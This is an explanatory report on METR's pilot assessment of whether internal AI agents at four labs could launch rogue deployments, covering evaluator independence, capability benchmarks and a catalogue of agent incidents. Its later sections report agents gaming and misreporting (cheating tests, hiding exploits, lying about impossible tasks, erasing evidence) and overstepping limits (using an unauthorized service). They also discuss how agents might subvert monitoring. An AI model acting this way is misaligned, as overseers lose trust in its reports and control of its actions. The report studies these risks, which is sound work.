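# METR's Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026

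## How the assessment was made, and how independent it was

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot assessment of whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission, and how well such an operation would survive the company's attempts to stop it. METR concluded that during those months the agents could plausibly start small operations of this kind, but could not make them very hard to find and shut down.

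METR published the report on 19 May 2026. This account is based on METR's executive summary, progress reports and catalogue of agent incidents, and on named accounts by others, not on the full text.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to Business Standard, Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed it in 2022. It grew out of the evaluation work of the Alignment Research Center, which announced in September 2023 that the team would become a separate organisation. METR is small for the job it has taken on, with around 35 employees in 2026, and Barnes said that it struggled to find qualified researchers despite having plenty of money.

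The report concerns internal agents, which are AI models that use tools and act over many steps inside the company that built them. A rogue deployment is a set of these agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Its robustness is how well it would withstand monitoring, investigation and attempts to shut it down. A handful of agents that nobody has noticed yet would count as a rogue deployment. A large group that survived a determined effort by the company to shut it down would also count, and would be far more serious.

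To judge how far along that scale the agents could get, METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether attempts could succeed given the safeguards. A rogue deployment needs all three, so a shortage of any one is reassuring, and METR concluded that the agents were short of means.

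### From single models to whole companies

Outside evaluators had mostly tested one model at a time, shortly before its public release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which METR published in January 2025, argued against relying on this practice. A company may use a model internally well before anyone outside knows it exists. During that time the model could sabotage research, copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) off the company's hardware, or win human supporters by persuasion or coercion. Some of this could happen while the model is still in training. A test just before release comes too late to catch any of it. METR argued that researchers who handle dangerous pathogens have to take precautions long before anything leaves the laboratory, and that AI developers should too.

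METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November of that year, turned this into a plan. METR would periodically assess each company "as an entity", then combine the assessments into a public judgement on the industry. The evidence would come from tests of the most advanced models, real-world effects, extrapolation and information requested from the companies. METR traced the idea to its August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, in which it had tried to determine whether that model, or one soon to follow it, posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control.

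The change matters for more than timing, because whether a rogue deployment succeeds depends partly on what permissions a company gives its agents, who reads the monitoring alerts, and how quickly anyone acts on them. An evaluator who only sends prompts to a model from outside the company will learn little about these company practices.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written after the pilot, called periodic assessments of companies "much more promising" than assessments at model release for judging risks from misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue ends their developers did not intend. METR also said that its broad access had let it put a bound on risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. The report was written for donors, which is a reason to discount its enthusiasm a little, but the underlying reasoning seems sound.

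### How the pilot ran

The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including raw chains of thought, which are the unedited reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers.

Each company also supplied non-public information on what the shared models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was. METR asked some of its questions through a common questionnaire. It ran its own evaluations on the shared models and on public ones, and drew on published research and system cards, the documents in which companies describe how they tested a model.

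METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which non-public facts about itself METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report only after those decisions. The public report organises the evidence into six key facts and treats the industry as a whole. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capability or safety. That may have made it easier for four competitors to take part, but it also means the public report gives readers little help in judging which company has the weakest safeguards.

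A METR researcher spent three weeks working inside Anthropic, testing the systems that monitor its agents. An Anthropic employee had initiated this exercise separately from the risk assessment, and METR included the findings. None of the other three companies hosted an equivalent exercise during the pilot, so METR had to rely more on what those companies told it about their safeguards.

METR published the report about nine weeks after the assessment window ended. That delay is not trivial by METR's own reckoning, because it expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to grow substantially within months.

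### What the companies could withhold

METR says outright that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability, and it lists the reasons.

The first is that a company could withdraw for any reason, with no announcement, until it approved the inclusion of some non-public information. The company with the most embarrassing private report would have had the most to gain from leaving. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers might not have been told if a fifth had joined and left.

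Participating companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves in the published report. METR noted a redaction only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it concedes was a subjective judgement. METR says that, apart from the cases it notes, the companies removed nothing important to those conclusions. But it also says that some "interesting pieces of color supporting our key claims" were removed without being flagged, so the published report contains somewhat less supporting evidence than METR saw.

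METR sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date to notify them, not to ask for their approval. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. This is ordinary practice in many kinds of reporting.

METR says that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected its judgement. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment. A claim had to fail on both counts to be dropped, which limits the concern, but METR alone decided which claims failed, and it did so while hoping that the companies would invite it back.

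### Is a dependent evaluator a weak check?

Mother Jones reports that critics question METR's ability to serve as a check on Anthropic when it relies on Anthropic's cooperation. A reader who commented under METR's summary similarly concluded from its list of limits that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation. No company is required to give METR access, so one that dislikes a report can offer less next time without giving a reason.

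Besides METR's institutional ties to AI companies, some of its staff have strong social ties to those companies' employees, as METR acknowledged in May 2026. During a later study of Anthropic, one co-author received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR has since changed its conflict-of-interest policy so that anyone who receives such an offer would have to step aside.

METR replies that it stands by its claims and conclusions despite all this. It says the pilot agreements gave the companies no right to approve the public report, whereas some earlier arrangements required METR to submit its evaluations for review and approval. It also says it takes no payment from AI companies for this work, though it acknowledges on its *Featured Research* page that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have provided access and tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models.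 A staff member told Mother Jones that METR considers it extremely important to minimise pressure from professional, material or social connections to the companies.

The companies could not veto METR's text, but they could stop it from including non-public facts. METR was therefore free to state any conclusion, though it could not always publish the evidence for it.

METR has been willing to criticise a company that hosted it, which is some evidence of its independence. On 8 May 2026, eleven days before the pilot report came out, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in one of Anthropic's risk reports and said that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the argument's analytical rigour and found that a staff survey cited by Anthropic provided little evidence about the level of risk. The review does not rule out subtler influence, such as METR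 dropping a sentence or accepting a redaction, and METR admits to such effects.

Companies would presumably prefer to hear that their agents could not start a rogue deployment at all. METR said that the agents plausibly could, so deference to the companies is a poor explanation for that finding. Deference is more of a concern for the reassuring finding, that the agents could not make such a deployment highly robust. But that finding depends largely on the agents' capabilities, which METR could test for itself.

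### Later assessments on different terms

The pilot's terms did not become the norm, and within six weeks of the pilot report one of its four participants, OpenAI, was again approving what METR published. In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR early access to a model called GPT-5.6 Sol and updated answers to parts of the pilot questionnaire. METR (2026) disclosed that it did this work under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the resulting post.

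A second arrangement with OpenAI gave METR more access to the company. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, describes the terms. The two researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

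OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, from which OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions. Some of their earlier evaluations did not have this restriction. In the pilot, METR at least decided for itself when a redaction was important enough to mention. Both groups said they expect more transparency in future.

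The third case is METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. This time METR examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of any speed-up came from using AI to build AI. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI systems building better AI systems) quotes METR's account of the material it saw, which included test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of material that it deemed too sensitive.

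METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It was highly uncertain about this figure and said it would not be surprised if the truth were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

A reader cannot check most of the evidence for this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to describe its level of access, to say that redactions existed and to say whether a finding depended on them, and it did so. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which METR wrote that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic,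 accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. His argument is serious, but a company could make it about almost any evidence of rapid progress.

Within weeks, the redactions made it hard for outsiders to assess an objection to METR's conclusion. Luisa Rodriguez recounts the objection, from the philosopher Toby Ord, in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*. The main public evidence is a series of test scores, which METR found had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Ord noted that one model in the series, Mythos, came out of a much bigger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump reduces the speed-up to about 1.4 times.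 The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris answered that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left unredacted. He may well be right, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check.

McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions match his own. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it has now crossed a threshold it had set for itself, at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. These statements make a large error by METR less likely, though Anthropic and METR were looking at the same hidden data. If the speedup estimate is roughly right, a verdict about agents from February and March will also go out of date sooner.

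### Embedded evaluators and the second round

METR's pilot and the two later studies suggest that more access does not by itself bring more disclosure. The public saw only a small part of what METR saw inside OpenAI and Anthropic in the second half of 2026. Proposals for embedded assessments try to set the terms in advance. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines these as reviews that give independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually on its premises. The paper describes METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March as the first embedded assessment for frontier AI.

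They recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer would have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. Evaluators would keep editorial control, so a company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable, and they would indicate whether any redaction is material to the conclusions. The Anthropic study did indicate whether redactions were material, but the redactions were broad. The OpenAI monitoring review fell short on both conditions.

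Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI followed with a similar pledge. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff employee-like access. Embedding evaluators should make it easier to investigate unexpected findings, but it does little to reduce their dependence on the companies, which critics complain of, because access remains at each company's discretion. Legal duties would do more to reduce that dependence. Charnock and colleagues point to an Illinois measure, SB 315, under which large developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it.

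METR said in May that it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, and that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public. No second report had been found by early December. On 23 October, METR's home page listed only the February to March edition. Its *Updates* page showed no second round on 23 November, but that page also omits the first report, so this is weak evidence.

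## Capability tests: what the agents could and could not do

METR based its reassuring finding about robustness on evidence of what the agents were bad at. It drew on the companies' accounts of how they used agents internally, four of its own benchmarks and two others, and its research on how well benchmark results carry over to real work. It also set eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight, and considered public information on how AI performs in practice and notable absences of evidence.

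METR concluded that agents were doing significant engineering work at the companies. They could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. Such projects include rewriting an existing program, finding security vulnerabilities and making code run faster. The agents were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an adversary.

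### Time horizons

METR's best-known capability measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable measurement, it may use an expert's estimate. The AI model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve relating the chance of success, p, to the human time, t. The curve has this form:

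p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The parameter b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is always shorter than h, and would be a quarter of h if b were 1.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long a model can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a model with a 16-hour horizon does not have an even chance at every 16-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of someone new to the project, and an employee who already knew the code would probably be faster.

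In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), an 80,000 Hours podcast episode about the pilot, notes that METR does not say whether it tested Mythos Preview for the report. The figure is therefore only a rough guide to what the internal agents could do.

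The interval is wide because only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite take humans 16 hours or longer. To locate h, METR needs tasks that the model mostly completes and longer ones that it mostly fails. If a model does well on nearly everything, there is very little data on where its success rate would drop to half. METR (2026) had enlarged the suite in January from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number lasting 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, but within months the suite again had too few tasks that were hard enough for the models.

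Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had already strained it. Ajeya Cotra, who led the pilot report with Hjalmar Wijk, gave that model's horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). She did not take the number literally, partly because the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. Her colleague Joel Becker said in an interview quoted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

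Time horizons are hard to compare over time because equal multiples of human time are not always equal increases in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the AI systems. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a problem for extrapolating from the early part of the trend. It matters less for Mythos Preview, because equal multiples do roughly match equal increases in difficulty on longer tasks.

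The suite's more serious limitation for assessing rogue deployments is the kind of task it contains. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. The original tasks involve no other agents, very few penalize a single mistake, and the environment generally stays the same unless the agent changes it. No model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, though those models are now old. A rogue deployment would have to evade staff and monitoring systems looking for it, and one mistake could expose it, so a long time horizon on METR's suite is weak evidence that an agent could manage this.

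### Recreating whole programs

MirrorCode is a benchmark for much longer projects. An agent has to recreate a complete program without access to its source code or the internet, but it can run the original from the command line to see how it behaves. The agent's version must produce exactly the same output, including on tests that the agent never sees while it works. Epoch AI, a research institute, developed the benchmark with METR, which also supported it with a grant. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented preliminary results in April, after the pilot's assessment window but before its report came out.

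Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters and cryptography tools. One is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7, a later Anthropic model, recreated it in 14 hours for $251, and the best AI-written versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI assistance would need between 2 and 17 weeks. Even the lower end of that range is far longer than the longest tasks in the time-horizon suite.

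The programs are open source, so the models may have seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation. Models recreated several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on some that did, which suggests that memorisation does not explain most of the results. Epoch AI could not rule out that it helped.

When The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported the benchmark scores, Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and every model failed on the most complex programs. Progress had still been fast. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) quotes the developers' finding that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

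### Work that is hard to check

Agents did much worse at running a business. 80,000 Hours reports a trial in which Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It earned nothing in any of four runs. In a separate experiment, Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The AI ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. Its scheduling mistakes also closed the shop for three days.

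METR explains the contrast by "hill-climbing", which means making many small attempts, finding out quickly whether each one worked, and building on the successes. An agent recreating gotree can compare its output with the original any number of times, but an agent running a shop may not learn that a decision was bad until weeks later, after it has spent the money. METR found agents "much weaker in domains that made hill-climbing difficult or risky". Slow feedback also makes training harder, because companies improve models largely by rewarding successful attempts.

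Four runs of one model and a single shop are too little evidence for such a general claim. Many people with $5,000 and four days would also earn nothing, so the first result means little without a human comparison. The shop result is stronger evidence, since a competent manager probably wouldn't make those mistakes. But shopkeeping differs from programming in many ways besides how easy the work is to check. For example, models have probably had far more practice at programming.

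METR has better evidence than these anecdotes. In earlier studies, it found that agents did worse on messier software tasks and scored substantially lower when METR graded their work holistically instead of with automatic tests. These comparisons stay within software, so they avoid the main problem with the shop. To test judgement about adversaries directly, METR's researcher at Anthropic compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for subverting the company's monitoring. The best internal models scored near chance at telling them apart. With only 32 items, the test could miss modest skill, but it would have detected strong skill.

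Other results fit METR's explanation less well. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model as quickly as possible. Success is easy to measure, and the record is now under two minutes. METR let six AI models work on the problem, with up to $10,000 per run, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 for each 1%. The agents started from a version that people had already optimised heavily, and gains this small are hard to tell from random variation. Still, fast feedback was evidently not enough once further progress depended on original ideas.

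OpenAI's figures on its own research work also fit poorly with the theory that ease of checking alone determines how well agents do, since one would then expect better results on software than on communication. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports estimated success rates of 69% for communication tasks and 58% for analysis, but only 43% for building research infrastructure. The communication tasks may have been easier, or the standard for success lower. Even so, ease of checking is probably one major influence among several.

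The verdict for February and March does not depend on why agents were poor at stealth and strategy. METR needed to establish only that they were, and it tested for those weaknesses directly. The explanation matters more for predicting how long the weaknesses will last. If agents struggle because companies lack a good training signal for judgement, a company that found one could quite quickly remove much of the protection these weaknesses provide.

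### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

By June 2026, cheating had become as big an obstacle to measurement as the shortage of long tasks. Cheating here means getting credit for a task in a way its setter did not intend. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

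| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, even though they are based on the same attempts by the same model. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to complete the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The upper limit of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

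METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Instead, it used other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the standard figure would put the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos. METR's judgment seems plausible, but it relied on OpenAI's numbers and an extrapolation because METR's own test had stopped working.

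METR's standard method is also rather poorly suited to the question of rogue deployments. It counts getting at hidden source code as a failure, which makes sense for estimating how much legitimate work a model can do, but that skill could help an agent act without permission.

### Capability by late November 2026

METR has since tried to fix its measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's newest results for public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but judgement remained weaker than coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations,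 its staff considered none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation-design task is a much better test of METR's theory than the shop was, because METR's staff do this work themselves and can recognise a good result.

OpenAI's internal data shows rapid improvement, but from a lower starting point than the benchmarks imply. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated rate at which agents completed research tasks on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Also in March, METR put the time horizon of an early Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

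Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmark charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. Some of the gap arises because the models are different and because METR's human times are for people new to a project, who take longer than OpenAI's own researchers would. But those differences seem unlikely to explain all of it, and Naam is right that a 16-hour horizon should not be read as two days of a researcher's work.

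Companies have also kept releasing new models, and Zvi's *AI #196* mentions OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 and Google's Gemini Neon among the recent ones. The agents METR assessed in February and March are now several releases old. METR's tests still found weak judgement in November, but OpenAI's success rate on the longer research tasks had more than doubled in seven months, so the spring results probably understate what internal agents can do today.

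## Recorded cases of agents acting against instructions

METR's evidence about agents' motives comes largely from cases in which agents did things they evidently weren't supposed to do. METR found that such behavior was routine on hard tasks. As far as METR knows, the agents were trying to finish a task or appear to have finished it, not to gain lasting power.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. METR collected them for the pilot report and left out evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR also considered what the companies' training methods encourage, the companies' own adversarial tests, and experiments on "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a bad trait. It put little weight on artificial demonstrations of misalignment. This seems reasonable, since a model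 that misbehaves in a contrived scenario might not do so in ordinary work.

### The 44 incidents

| Where METR found the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests of the models that companies shared | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards: Claude Mythos Preview | 13 |
| Anthropic's system cards: Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 |
| Anthropic's system cards: Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
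| Companies in the pilot, anonymously | 2 |

METR found the 24 public incidents by having an AI agent search documents, and kept every individual incident described in enough detail. It believes most of these happened during real use. The 18 incidents from its own tests are the ones it found most interesting in a quick review.

In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both went beyond its task and tried to conceal something. In 5, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents "if applied".

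Some agents tried to remove traces of what they had done. 80,000 Hours describes an Anthropic model that decided a cryptographic puzzle was too hard to solve properly, so it tricked the checker with an exploit designed to delete itself afterwards. While the model ran the cleanup commands, Anthropic saw activity in "features" (patterns inside the model) that researchers have linked to strategic manipulation. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* describes an internal OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to use particular software and added code to erase the evidence. These cases are consistent with METR's finding about logs, because the transcript still records the command an agent used to delete a file, even if someone who looked only at the finished work might have noticed nothing.

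### How METR graded severity

METR scored each incident for overreach and for deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) or using resources it was not meant to have. Deception is what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal its actions, such as lying to the user, discouraging questions, or choosing a method because it was less likely to be noticed.

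Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. In higher tiers, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the highest, it resists an active human investigation or an effort to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then placed each incident within its tier. It scored overreach by how hard it would have been for a person to achieve the same thing, and deception by how hard the behaviour would have been to discover reliably.

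Two cases illustrate the difference between the scales. In one, an agent accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem it was meant to solve. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article by the advocacy group Secure AI Now, reports that the agent deliberately widened its confidence interval so the result would not look "implausibly tight". 80,000 Hours, apparently describing the same case, says the agent reasoned that a perfect score might reveal the cheating. This is mainly a case of deception, since the agent had not broken into anything.

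In the other case, Opus 4.6 was supposed to use GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, through an account it had a password for, but the account had run out of credit. Opus 4.6 recognised that it had been instructed to use GPT-3.5, but also noted that the scorer checked only the output. It searched online for a free AI model and used that instead. This is mainly overreach, because the agent knowingly used a resource that the task did not allow. These placings are illustrative, not METR's own scores.

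Opus 4.7 was the grader, and a model might grade behaviour like its own leniently. Seven of the incidents involve Opus 4.7 itself, and another 14 involve other Anthropic models. Any leniency would have a limited effect, because the grader was used to order incidents within a tier.

A more serious problem for judging motive is that the overreach scores partly measure skill. An agent that does something difficult gets a higher score than one that does something easy, even if both are equally willing to break the rules. This suits METR's purpose of comparing the incidents with what a rogue deployment would require, and METR highlights the incidents that came close to what a minimal rogue deployment would have needed.

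### How often agents cheated

METR judged more than 100 solutions from the shared models to be cheating. Its catalogue does not give the total number of solutions, so the rate of cheating cannot be calculated from it. The count also excludes failed attempts to cheat.

Secure AI Now reports that 16% of apparently successful runs on METR's hardest evaluation tasks, those that take people longest, involved cheating. METR presents the figure as a minimum. It excludes failed runs, even those in which an agent tried to cheat. It therefore indicates how far to trust an apparent success, but probably understates how often agents tried to cheat.

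Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one programming task when METR made the task hard enough, according to a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes from the report. This figure includes failed attempts to cheat, so it is not comparable with the 16%. It also comes from a single, deliberately difficult task, so it does not measure Opus 4.6's normal rate of cheating.

80,000 Hours notes that companies report much lower rates in their own documents. It attributes the gap to task difficulty, since cheating becomes very common only when tasks are extremely hard or impossible. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and the model lied about completing it in 29% of samples. The two previous models did so in 7% and 10%. This test measures how a model behaves when it cannot succeed honestly, which may be quite different from how it behaves on ordinary tasks. But companies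 keep giving agents harder work, so honesty only on easy tasks isn't very reassuring.

Instructions can also affect how often agents cheat. A participant in a one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, tested o3, an older OpenAI model, on a task that required it to train a model. It cheated in all 10 runs. Stating more clearly that it had to do the training itself made no difference, but adding a single line that threatened disqualification for cheating reduced the number to 3 in 10. The samples are small, though a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. Warnings may not always work. Futurism describes an Anthropic agent that cheated after being told not to. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* adds that the software around a model can influence how often cheating appears.

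All such rates depend on someone noticing the cheating. When NIST, the US government's standards agency, reviewed cheating in its own agent evaluations, people confirmed every successful case it reported. NIST still warned that its detection tool may have missed some cases, and that its figures show what the tool detected, not how a model behaves in general. METR's later test of GPT-5.6 Sol found a higher detected cheating rate than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the cheating made the model's time horizon impossible to pin down. METR's rates need the same caution as NIST's, because a model that hid its cheating better would have a lower detected rate.

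### Limits of the sample

The catalogue shows what agents have done, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often they do it. METR picked the most interesting incidents from its own tests, and companies presumably wrote up the ones they considered worth reporting. The counts of 25 cases of combined overreach and deception and 5 cases of more convincing deception therefore cannot be converted into rates for agents in general.

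Selection may also hide the worst behaviour. METR says that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch. The finding that no agent effectively erased its logs is only weak reassurance, because an agent that successfully concealed its actions would not appear in the catalogue. I expect most attempts left some trace, given how bad agents were at stealth in METR's tests, but the catalogue can't confirm that inference.

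The catalogue also cannot be used to rank developers. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, 3 from OpenAI, and none from Google or Meta. These counts mostly reflect how much each company publishes. A company that investigates its agents thoroughly and describes what it finds will look worse in such a list than one that doesn't disclose incidents.

CheatBench, a later benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives a very different impression. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a cheating rate of 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest of any model. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came next at 39%, while Google's Gemini had 75% and xAI's Grok 78%. The results show that counting incidents by company would be misleading, but they don't show which company's agents behaved best in February and March, because these models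 are newer than the ones METR assessed.

### From cheating to a motive for rogue deployment

Cheating on a programming test is very different from secretly running agents on a company's computers, but one argument links them through training. Companies reward a model when its work passes a check, so a model that fools the check gets the same reward as one that did the work. Each undetected cheat therefore makes similar behaviour more likely. 80,000 Hours points out that models get more opportunities to fool the check as companies train them on tasks that are harder to verify.

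The other part of the argument is that agents usually have to finish their tasks before their computing budget runs out. An agent that started extra copies of itself on machines nobody was watching would have more computing power and a better chance of finishing. 80,000 Hours considers this the main reason a model might start a rogue deployment in mid-2026. The agent would not need to hate its developers or want power for its own sake.

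Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training may teach models to evade monitors because that is the most efficient way to obtain a reward. If so, an agent that learned to fool a grader could also try to fool the company's security staff.

The argument is plausible, but the incidents support its early steps much better than its last one. The GPT-3.5 case comes closest to supporting the last step, since the agent ran out of an approved resource and found another without permission. But it used a free internet service rather than taking over company machines, and it had no further use for the service once the task was done.

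METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. This is fairly good evidence that such behaviour was not common, because agents were bad at hiding things and some would probably have been caught if many had been seeking power. It is much weaker evidence against rare attempts, particularly where nobody was monitoring.

The motive these incidents support, finishing the task, is also limited. On its own, it gives an agent a reason to start a small unauthorised operation, but little reason to keep it going for weeks or to resist shutdown after the task is over. The evidence therefore fits METR's conclusion about small rogue deployments reasonably well, but offers far less support for the idea that agents would try to make one robust.

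Secure AI Now accepts that METR does not attribute coherent long-term goals to the agents, but argues that only capability separates cheating to finish a task from subverting oversight to preserve autonomy. The incidents don't establish this. A more capable agent would be better at subverting oversight but wouldn't necessarily want autonomy, and it might honestly finish some tasks on which current agents cheat. Secure AI Now is right, however, that hiding evidence and reasoning about detection would be much more dangerous in a more capable agent, whatever its goal.

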